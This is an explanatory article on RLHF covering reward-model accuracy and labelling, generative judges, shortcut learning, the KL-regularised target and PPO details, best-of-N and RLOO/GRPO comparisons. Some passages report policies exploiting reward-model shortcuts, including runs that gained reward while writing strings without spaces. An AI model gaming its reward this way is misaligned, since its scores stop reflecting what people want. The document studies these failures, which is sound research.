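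Accuracy figures from different tests aren't comparable, because accuracy depends partly on how clearly one answer in each pair is better. The Llama-based Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scores 96.4% on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better answer. It scores 77.3% on a benchmark of real human preferences.

More data and larger models both make reward models more accurate, up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Collecting the labels took thousands of hours, so a larger model was an attractive alternative to more data. But the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person, which left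 little room for further gains from either.

### AI-written labels and large curated datasets

Since then, developers have cut the cost of labelling by asking language models to choose the better response. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a good test of how well this works, because Liu and colleagues compared human and AI labels within one project. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, many already labelled by AI, from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

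The procedure has two stages. In the first, people carefully check a small set of pairs, and language models label a larger set using prompts that include similar human-labelled pairs. A reward model is trained on the AI labels and tested on the human ones. For each pair it gets wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for the next round, so the new labels concentrate on the kinds of pairs the model misjudges. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

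The second stage uses no human labour. It accepts an existing label if it matches the prediction of the best reward model so far, and otherwise uses the language models to choose the label. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provides another filter.

The team tested the main components only on the first round, since repeating the full procedure would have taken too long. Language models without human examples improved the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved the score by 0.9 points more than having them judge without examples.

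How people did the checking mattered even more. In a separate comparison, labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when they had written guidance on what mattered for each pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines, run code and consult other AI systems. The quality of human labels therefore depends on the guidance and tools labellers have.

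In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting collection did not improve results. But 290,000 pairs from the curated set were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models all used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

In 2020, by contrast, filtering labels didn't help OpenAI, probably because its labels contained a different kind of error from those in the public datasets. OpenAI's labellers had trained for the same task, and many of their disagreements concerned close calls, whereas many labels in the public datasets marked the worse response as better. When the Skywork team reversed labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

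These figures measure how well reward models judge fixed responses, and a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy. The AI labellers were models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may need less human guidance.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and produces its judgement as text. In the simplest version, a developer gives an ordinary chatbot the prompt, two responses and instructions for judging them, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes a version that omits the explanation and uses the probability of a particular word as the score.

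Developers can train these judges too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) explains the usual method, which is itself reinforcement learning. The judge writes its analysis and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. A judge can get that reward for the wrong reasons, for instance by preferring the correct answer because of its neat layout. The paper proposes scoring the judge's stated reasons against human ones and multiplying the two rewards, so a correct verdict with poor reasons gets little reward.

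The main drawback of generative judges is the compute they need. A standard reward model needs one pass through the network for each response, whereas a generative judge may write hundreds of words. A PPO run can require a million scores. Two recent designs save the long analysis for difficult cases. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scores and written reasoning in one network. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) produces five quick answers and reasons at length only if they disagree too much.

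Evidence on whether the extra writing improves accuracy is mixed. The survey reports that generative models perform better on unfamiliar data, but Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than standard reward models on the usual tests. In the Skywork comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model scored 92.8% on a test of resistance to misleading style, and the best generative judge with a reported result scored 83.9%. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% and the Skywork model 80.0%. o3-mini's advantage was largest in coding, where it made no mistakes, while the Skywork model was better on questions of knowledge. This pattern makes sense if written reasoning helps mainly when the answer can be worked out step by step. The generative judges in this comparison are old, and newer ones may well have changed the ranking.

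### Scores for unfinished responses

A standard reward model produces a score at every token, but the loss uses only the last one, and the others are close to noise. In Nikulkov's experiments, the response with the higher score halfway through was the eventual winner between 48% and 52% of the time for Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and 60% of the time for the largest model.

Nikulkov's remedy is to train each partial score to equal the expected final score, given the text so far. If half of the responses that begin in a certain way end up with a score of 2 and the other half with 0, the partial score should be 1. Two terms added to the usual loss push the scores in that direction:

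- **Lookahead** penalises the squared difference between each partial score and the final score. The number that minimises an average squared difference is the mean, so this term leads to the expected value.
- **Smoothness** penalises the squared difference between one token's score and the next, because most tokens barely change the quality of a response.

Both terms adjust only the earlier score and hold the later one fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by distorting the network's final scores.

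With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy halfway through a response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed at about 93.5%. Smaller models gained less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version reached only 57.6% at the halfway point. In one example, a response listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as the later numbers were correct.

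The partial scores can also replace the separate value function that PPO normally needs. Using one model for both reward and value cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with no loss of quality. But the expected final score depends on which policy finishes the response, so the estimates may become less accurate as the policy changes. Nikulkov's method is also worse at finding mistakes than models trained on labels for each step. On a test of locating errors in mathematical solutions, it scored 44.9, while a much larger model trained on such labels scored 78.3.

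Half a response is enough to predict the winner almost 90% of the time, which is a little surprising. Perhaps good responses are usually good from the beginning, or perhaps the reward model relies on features such as tone and layout, which are visible early but don't show whether the answer is right.

### Shortcuts and one attempt to remove them

Training pushes a reward model to use any feature that helps predict the labels, even if labelers didn't base their choices on it. If the preferred response in a dataset is usually the longer one, a reward model can reduce its loss by giving longer responses higher scores. Developers call such a feature a shortcut. A reward model that relies on a shortcut can look accurate on similar data but still have false preferences that a policy can later exploit.

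Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased toward longer summaries by asking people to make small edits that improved a summary. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which other people preferred it. When the improvements made the summary shorter, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, compared with 76.4% for people. The model was otherwise sensitive to meaning, and scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in it.

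Better data can make a reward model less reliant on shortcuts such as style. On the style test from the Skywork comparison, an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model chose correctly 88.9% of the time when style favoured the right answer and 42.1% when it favoured the wrong one. The new 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model scored 97.0% and 86.5%.

Developers can also correct for a known shortcut, for example by subtracting points for length, but they need to know in advance which shortcuts exist and whether each one raises or lowers scores. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) found that standard reward models for mathematics gave longer answers lower scores, the opposite of the bias in OpenAI's summaries. The paper also argues that a reward model can inherit shortcuts from its starting model as well as learn them from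 the labels.

CausalRM doesn't need a list of shortcuts. It splits the information in the hidden state into two parts, one meant for the real causes of preference and one for everything else. The linear head calculates the score from the first part alone. A second head learns to predict the labels from the other part, while the network that produces that part receives the reverse of that head's training signal, so it learns to make the prediction fail. The network must also be able to reconstruct the hidden state from both parts together, which stops it from discarding information. A further penalty limits how much information the first part can hold.

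To test this, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones, which made the phrase a shortcut for predicting preference. In the test data, they added it equally often to both. Compared with training on clean data, the standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's fell by 1.7. In mathematics, CausalRM's scores also hardly changed with answer length.

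CausalRM's training objective does not identify why a labeller chose a response, so the method can't guarantee what its name implies. If length predicts the labels, it is useful to the first part, and the second head gives the network a reason to remove it from the other part. The case for CausalRM therefore rests on its results, but a planted phrase is much simpler than most real shortcuts.

Yang and colleagues also used PPO to train mathematics policies with several of these reward models. The standard one had a ranking accuracy of 67.9%, and the policy trained with it solved 67.8% of the test problems, barely more than the SFT model's 66.9%. CausalRM's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 70.1%, but its policy solved 74.0%. A third reward model, InfoRM, was 66.1% accurate, and its policy solved 48.0%. These differences under one optimiser suggest that the reward model can determine whether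 training helps at all, though PPO settings that suit one reward model may not suit another.

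## What PPO does with the score

A reward model can score responses but can't write them. To use it to get better responses, a developer has to define the best policy and then train the language model towards it. PPO does only the training, and the formula that gives the best policy doesn't include PPO.

### The target

For a prompt x, RLHF normally looks for the policy π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

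Here y is a response from the policy, r(x, y) is its score and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to generate a response, each occurrence of that response counts as log 2, or about 0.69, in the average.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation of the best policy. It starts by defining a candidate:

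π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Putting this expression into the objective in place of the score makes the reference model cancel out, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

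The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The formula for π* contains the reward, the reference model and β, but no optimiser. Any method that fully maximised the objective would therefore produce the same policy, and the choice of method would only affect how efficiently training reached it. The formula also doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to rewards from human preferences and to rewards from answers that a program can check. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to train a policy without a separate reward model.

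Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, which updates a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the starting belief, the scores are the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. They argue that this separates the choice of target from the choice of how to approximate it. It also distinguishes a target that misrepresents what people want from training that fails to reach the target.

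### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e², which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each number by their total, 2.15, gives the best policy's probabilities.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
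| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |

With β = 1, the best policy still writes B slightly more often than C, because the reference model writes B three times as often. A policy that always wrote C would score 2, but its KL divergence would be log 10, or 2.30, so the objective would be −0.30. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives 0.50, and the best policy gives 0.77.

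As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the policy can concentrate only on responses that the reference model gives some probability. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the policy would collapse onto one response even if the scores were perfect. Developers usually want a model that can write more than one good story, so the penalty would be useful even if the reward model made no errors.

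Suppose the reward model swaps the scores of B and C, so that B scores 2 and C scores 1. With β = 1, the best policy now writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09, and its average on the original scores falls from 1.06 to 0.89. Lowering β to 0.5 makes the policy follow the mistaken scores more closely, so it writes B 92% of the time. Its average on the original scores is then 1.01, compared with 1.59 for a policy trained on the correct scores at the same β. In this example, β controls how far the policy moves towards the responses that the scores favour.

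### Why the formula isn't enough

With three possible responses, you can calculate the best policy by hand, but a real language model has far too many for anyone to compute Z(x) by summing over them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10²²⁵ possible texts of 48 tokens, the maximum length of a summary in OpenAI's 2020 project.

Developers also can't improve the policy by passing the reward model's gradient back through the text, as they would with an ordinary training loss. Choosing a word is a discrete step, and a small change in the network's weights either changes the word or doesn't. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem by adjusting probabilities. They sample a response, work out how much better or worse it was than expected, and change the weights in proportion to

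advantage × gradient of log π(token | text so far).

The advantage is how much better a choice turned out than expected, and it can be negative. Lambert notes that the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update.

### One PPO update

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's summarisation project using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Its settings show what one PPO update involves.

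The policy writes one summary for each of 512 Reddit posts. The reward model gives each finished summary a single score. The reference model then calculates its own probability of generating the same tokens.

Next, the program combines the score with the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the score arrives at the end of the response and the penalty is spread over the tokens. Each token costs

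β × (log π(token) − log π_ref(token)).

Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the policy gave a token a 40% chance and the reference model gave it 20%, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035. A token earns a small bonus if its probability is lower under the policy than under the reference model. These amounts add up to β times the log ratio for the whole response.

The value model then helps to decide which tokens deserve the credit. At every token it predicts the total reward still to come. Suppose a summary of the gymnastics post begins "28-year-old man wants to take up", and the value model predicts 1.0. The policy continues with "surfing", which the man already does, and the prediction drops to 0.2. With a KL cost of 0.03 for that token, the result is 0.83 worse than expected:

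surprise = reward at this token + next prediction − current prediction = −0.03 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.83.

Because the predictions may be wrong, PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds the surprises at later tokens to this number with steadily smaller weights. Huang and colleagues multiply the weight by 0.95 per token, so a surprise ten tokens later counts for about 60%. A multiplier of 0 would count only the surprise at that token, while a multiplier of 1 would make the advantage the reward that actually followed minus the prediction. Higher multipliers make the estimate less dependent on the value model's accuracy but add more noise from the rest of the response.

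The last step updates the weights. Sampling text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and Huang and colleagues take four. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the summaries. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token),

where π_old is the policy as it was when it wrote the batch. For each token, PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities, ρ × advantage and clip(ρ) × advantage, where clip(ρ) replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

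Suppose a token had a 10% chance when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, PPO raises its probability until it passes 12%, where the token's gradient becomes zero. With a negative advantage, this happens once the probability falls below 8%. Clipping doesn't apply when the probability has moved the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 7%, PPO still raises it with the full gradient, because the unclipped quantity is then the smaller one.

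Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further but doesn't strictly limit it, because updates for other tokens can still change it. Meanwhile, training reduces the value model's squared prediction error. The program then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one. A million summaries make about 1,950 batches.

### Two different restraints

Clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy from changing too much. Clipping compares the policy with its own version at the start of the batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which never changes. A token whose probability grew by 20% with every batch would go from 1% to about 95% in 25 of the run's almost 2,000 batches. Clipping therefore affects how fast the policy changes, while the penalty affects the final policy.

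Clipping is part of PPO, while the penalty is an optional addition. Lambert reports that penalties have become less common as developers have moved to training on problems with checkable answers, and that many of them leave the penalty out.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made the original case for clipping with small networks trained on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. Replacing clipping with a KL penalty between successive policies gave at most 0.74. Using neither gave −0.39, mainly because training went very badly on one task.

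Those networks started from random weights, whereas RLHF starts with a model that already writes well. Later experiments also cast doubt on whether language models need clipping or a value model. PPO's results were already mixed in 2017. Across 49 Atari games, it had the best average score over the whole of training in 30, but ACER, an older and more complicated method, had the higher score at the end of training in 28. A large part of PPO's appeal was its simplicity, since it required changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program.

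### Four models in memory

In practice, PPO is heavy for language models because it uses four of them at once, as *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) explains.

| Model | What it is for | Does PPO train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Provides the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come at each token | Yes |

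In OpenAI's summarisation project, all four models were the same size, so training a policy of 6.7 billion parameters involved about 27 billion parameters in total. Users need only the policy. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight high-end graphics processors but still had to move the reference and reward models into ordinary memory when training their largest model.

PPO adds only the value model. A simpler policy gradient method would still need the policy and the reward model, plus the reference model if it used a KL penalty.

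Stiennon and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both started the value model as a copy of the reward model. This makes the first updates more useful than they would be with random weights, but the copy isn't a good value model yet, because the reward model was trained only on its score at the end of a response. In one example from the reproduction, a summary with a final score of 0.65 had scores between about −7 and −2 over most of its length. PPO has to turn these scores into sensible predictions while already using them to train the policy.

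### Where PPO breaks

Huang and colleagues wrote their paper because other teams had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's results. They list 25 implementation details. Ten concern the reward model, six the dataset and six PPO itself, and the other three cover supervised fine-tuning and general setup. Much of the difficulty therefore lies outside the algorithm, although these counts don't measure how important each detail is.

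Some of the mistakes would stop PPO from working properly without producing an error message:

- Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the same token's probability vary from one calculation to the next. The probability ratio is then no longer 1 before the first update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. The team turned dropout off.
- The reward model learns to score a response at the special token that marks its end. If the policy runs out of space before producing that token, the score is meaningless. The remedy is to give every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish in time.
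- Many programs use the same end token to fill the empty space after short texts. Supervised training ignores this filler, so the model never learns to stop, and it may go on writing after the summary should have ended.

Normalisation also causes trouble. PPO programs usually rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports much better results from this than from normalising the reward model's scores with a moving average. However, rescaling the advantages also keeps the gradient about the same size throughout training, even when little remains to learn, and the paper attributes a gradual decline late in training to this. Huang and colleagues found that when they rescaled the rewards as well, summaries became shorter and the judge preferred them less often, though summaries of equal length differed little.

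With these details in place, PPO worked well without much tuning. The team used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the reward model and PPO, without searching for a better one, and trained each size of model four times. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, but they also won more often at equal length.

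Two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models failed badly. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and one policy produced strings of words without spaces, beginning "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". Yet their total reward, including the KL penalty, was higher than in the other runs. Both policies had moved far from the reference model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, but at β = 0.05 the penalties were only about 2.5 and 4.25 points, less than the gain in score.

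In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the dropout mistake is a failure to reach the target, while the strings without spaces come from a bad target, since PPO did raise the total it was supposed to raise. The 1-billion-parameter reward model was the weakest of the three, with a ranking accuracy of 63%. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger two. This suggests that the reward model was the cause, but the policies in these runs were also the smallest, so the experiment can't fully separate the reward model's effect from that of policy size.

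### Why the optimiser can still matter

The formula describes the optimal policy, which real training doesn't reach. With β = 0.05, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The optimal policy would therefore write almost only the highest-scoring texts that the reference model could plausibly produce. The two failed runs had higher totals than the others of their size, which suggests that the successful runs did well partly because they stopped well short of the maximum. This comparison is rough because each run had its own reward model, and their scales may differ.

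*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives results similar to stopping training early, once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference model.

An optimiser that stops short of the best policy can also do more harm than a flawed reward model. In the three-response example, suppose the scores are correct and β = 1, but training only reaches the best policy for β = 2. The probabilities are then 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, and the average score is 0.76. Full optimisation of the swapped scores gave a higher average, 0.89. So we can't tell from the formula alone which half of RLHF matters more, because that depends on how large the reward model's mistakes are and how far the optimiser gets.

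PPO also learns only from the responses it samples. A million summaries of about 117,000 posts is between eight and nine attempts per post. If the policy had a constant 1% chance of writing a particular excellent summary on each attempt, that summary would have only about an 8% chance of appearing during the run. The policy can still learn from good summaries of other posts, but the outcome depends on how well it generalises, which the formula leaves out.

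PPO does not always reach the best policy in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al.) reports that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, depending on the random seed. If every run had reached the best policy, the distances would have been the same. Some experiments therefore adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per batch when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when it was too close.

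Rafailov and colleagues tested PPO on writing positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward. At every distance from the reference model, PPO reached a lower reward than their own method, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap. They suggest that PPO has difficulty partly because it depends on a learned value model to remove noise from its gradient estimates. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores can make those estimates much noisier, even though it doesn't change the best policy. The test used a small model and a simple task, and Rafailov and colleagues were proposing a rival to PPO, although they did tune PPO's settings and normalise its rewards.

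Two ways of training can produce different policies even when the formula gives them the same solution. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy partway through training. In the three-response example, optimising fully with β = 1, resetting the reference model and optimising again gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, exactly the best policy for β = 0.5. In general, k rounds at β have the same solution as one round at β/k. In the paper's experiments, the two approaches matched on the reward model's score, but the policies trained with resets had a significantly higher true reward. The formula can't explain this difference, so the paper looks for the cause in the training dynamics.

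## Other optimisers with the same reward model

Researchers have replaced PPO with simpler methods while keeping the reward model the same, and the resulting policies have usually been as good or better. This supports the first of the three claims, that other optimisers do about as well. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the PPO runs in these comparisons look badly tuned. The methods also differ in how much compute they need and how often training fails, even when they produce similar policies.

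### Best-of-N

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses from the SFT model, requires no training. N plays the role of β, since a larger N gives higher scores and moves the output further from the reference model, which here is the SFT model.

The usual formula for that distance is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model can be derived by ranking the reference model's responses by score. Let u be the share of them that score below a given response. For a random response from the reference model, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, values near 1 are more likely, and the density is N·u^(N−1). Best-of-N therefore produces a given response N·u^(N−1) times as often as the reference model does. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, log N + (N − 1) log u, over best-of-N responses.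 The average of log u over those responses is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

When judged by the reward model's scores, the best of N responses beats a single fresh response at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest and N of them belong to the best-of-N sample.

| N | Distance from the formula | Highest possible win rate |
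|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the distance formula is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to contain duplicates, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when the model has few possible responses. If a model gives two answers equally often, best-of-N can at most make it always give the better one, so the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps growing as N increases.

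The formula's error is smaller in the earlier example with three responses. The reference model writes A, B and C, which score 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Best-of-4 returns C unless all four samples miss it, so it returns C 34% of the time, B 53% and A 13%. The true distance is 0.52, whereas the formula gives 0.64. Without any training, best-of-4 averages a score of 1.21, close to the 1.26 that the best possible policy at the true distance would average.

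Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-N had higher win rates than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at a given distance from the reference model, but the comparison depends on the measure of distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists bounds on best-of-N's distance under several other measures. Swapping the two policies in the KL divergence raises the bound for N = 16 from 1.84 to 12.2, because best-of-16 almost never returns the low-scoring responses that the reference model often writes.

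The drawback of best-of-N is that it takes more compute for every request. Best-of-16 generates and scores 16 responses, whereas a trained policy generates one. Best-of-N also can't move very far from the reference model with a practical number of samples. According to the formula, a distance of 19 would take about 485 million.

### OpenAI's comparison with PPO

OpenAI compared best-of-N with PPO in its 2020 summarisation project. In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues report that when policies from the two methods had the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality. The PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model to reach that reward.

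This comes close to testing directly whether PPO contributes anything beyond a higher score, but the paper marks the quality results "not shown". It does list how many labels OpenAI collected when directly comparing policies from the two methods. Three of these comparisons used the same 1.3-billion-parameter starting model and the same reward model.

| PPO policy | Distance | Best-of-N policy | Distance | Labels |
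|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.10 | 3.8 | N = 8 | 1.2 | 752 |
| β = 0.07 | 9.4 | N = 64 | 3.2 | 218 |
| β = 0.05 | 19.0 | N = 512 | 5.2 | 216 |

The paper reports neither the winners of these pairings nor the average rewards, so readers can't use them to confirm the finding. With about 216 labels, a win rate also has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, so either method could have a modest advantage despite the "similar quality".

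If the finding is right, the reward model's score predicted quality equally well whichever method produced the output. The finding also suggests that PPO's policy was some way from the ideal one, which has the highest possible average reward for its distance from the original model. Best-of-N got the same reward at a smaller distance, so PPO must have changed the model in ways that didn't raise its score.

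### Training on scored samples

Developers who want to avoid sampling many responses for every request can train the policy on scored samples instead. The simpler training methods all follow the same pattern. They sample responses, give each one a weight and change the policy in proportion to

weight × gradient of log π(response | prompt).

The weight replaces PPO's advantage. Below, R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response, and k is the number of responses per prompt.

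**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** gives the highest-scoring of the k responses a weight of 1 and the others 0. This is ordinary supervised training on one response, so it doesn't need PPO's value model, clipping or probability ratio. It also discards most of the information in the other responses' scores. If all k responses are poor, the policy is still trained to imitate the least bad one.

**REINFORCE**, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the weight R − b, where the baseline b is usually a running average of past rewards. Without a baseline, if all rewards were positive, updates would push the policy towards every response it wrote, and more strongly towards the better ones. Subtracting b removes much of the resulting noise without changing the average update, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. REINFORCE omits the same parts of PPO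 and treats the whole response as one action, so it doesn't estimate how much each token contributed to the reward.

**RLOO**, or REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, replaces the running average with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt:

weight = R_i − average of the other k − 1 rewards.

This baseline corrects for the difficulty of the prompt, which a running average can't do. A response's own reward plays no part in its baseline, and Zeng and colleagues note that the estimate remains unbiased, meaning right on average.

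**GRPO**, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the average of all k rewards and divides by their standard deviation:

weight = (R_i − average reward) / standard deviation.

GRPO usually keeps PPO's clipping and probability ratio and drops only the value model. It also usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective instead of subtracting it from each reward. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) writes RLOO and GRPO as the same objective with different weights.

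Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the running average is 2.5.

| Reward | Rejection sampling | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

REINFORCE encourages the third response because its reward is above the running average. RLOO and GRPO give it zero weight because its reward is only average for this prompt. The RLOO and GRPO weights have the same proportions here, but if the four rewards were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the RLOO weights would shrink to a tenth, while the GRPO weights would stay the same. GRPO therefore learns as much from a prompt with tiny reward differences as from one with large differences, even though tiny differences are more likely to be reward model errors.

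With human preferences, GRPO needs a learned reward model as much as PPO does. Some descriptions, including the one by Zeng and colleagues, present GRPO as a method that doesn't need one, which is true when a program can check the answers.

Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory. In OpenAI's summarisation project, it would have removed one of four equally large models. This would have saved more than a quarter of the memory, because PPO also stores the value model's gradients. RLOO and GRPO lose some of this saving because they sample several responses to each prompt.

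### The case against PPO's extra parts

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves a problem that RLHF mostly doesn't have. When a network starts from random weights, its attempts vary widely, so updates based on a few of them are noisy, and one bad update can ruin the policy. PPO reduces the noise by relying partly on the value model's predictions, which biases the updates when those predictions are wrong.

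After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model gives most of the probability at each step to a few tokens, so its updates should be less noisy and there is less reason to accept bias to reduce the noise further. Ahmadian and colleagues also question whether training needs to treat each token as a separate action when the reward model scores only finished responses.

They tested the argument by changing one part of PPO at a time.

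- **The value model's influence.** Ahmadian and colleagues set λ, the multiplier in generalised advantage estimation, to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward was highest at 1, where PPO relies on the value model least, and fell with each step down.
- **Clipping.** PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average, so the policy rarely changed enough for clipping to matter. Turning it off didn't hurt, and neither did removing the probability ratio as well. If anything, the reward rose slightly.

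With λ set to 1 and without clipping or the probability ratio, PPO becomes what the paper calls vanilla policy gradient, which still uses a value model, but only as a baseline.

The main experiments compared complete methods on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. The policies were a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and, for dialogue only, a Llama model with 7 billion. For each dataset and starting model, all the methods in the table used the same reward model. GPT-4 compared their responses with the reference summaries or, for dialogue, with the preferred responses in the dataset.

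| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Rejection sampling, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| Rejection sampling, 2 samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
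| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

PPO came last in every column of Ahmadian and colleagues' results. They write that vanilla policy gradient beat it by between 3.2% and 20.3%, though the smallest gap in the results is 2.8 percentage points. REINFORCE with a running-average baseline, which has no value model, led PPO by 3.1 to 23.3 points, and RLOO with four samples led it by 10.3 to 32.1 points.

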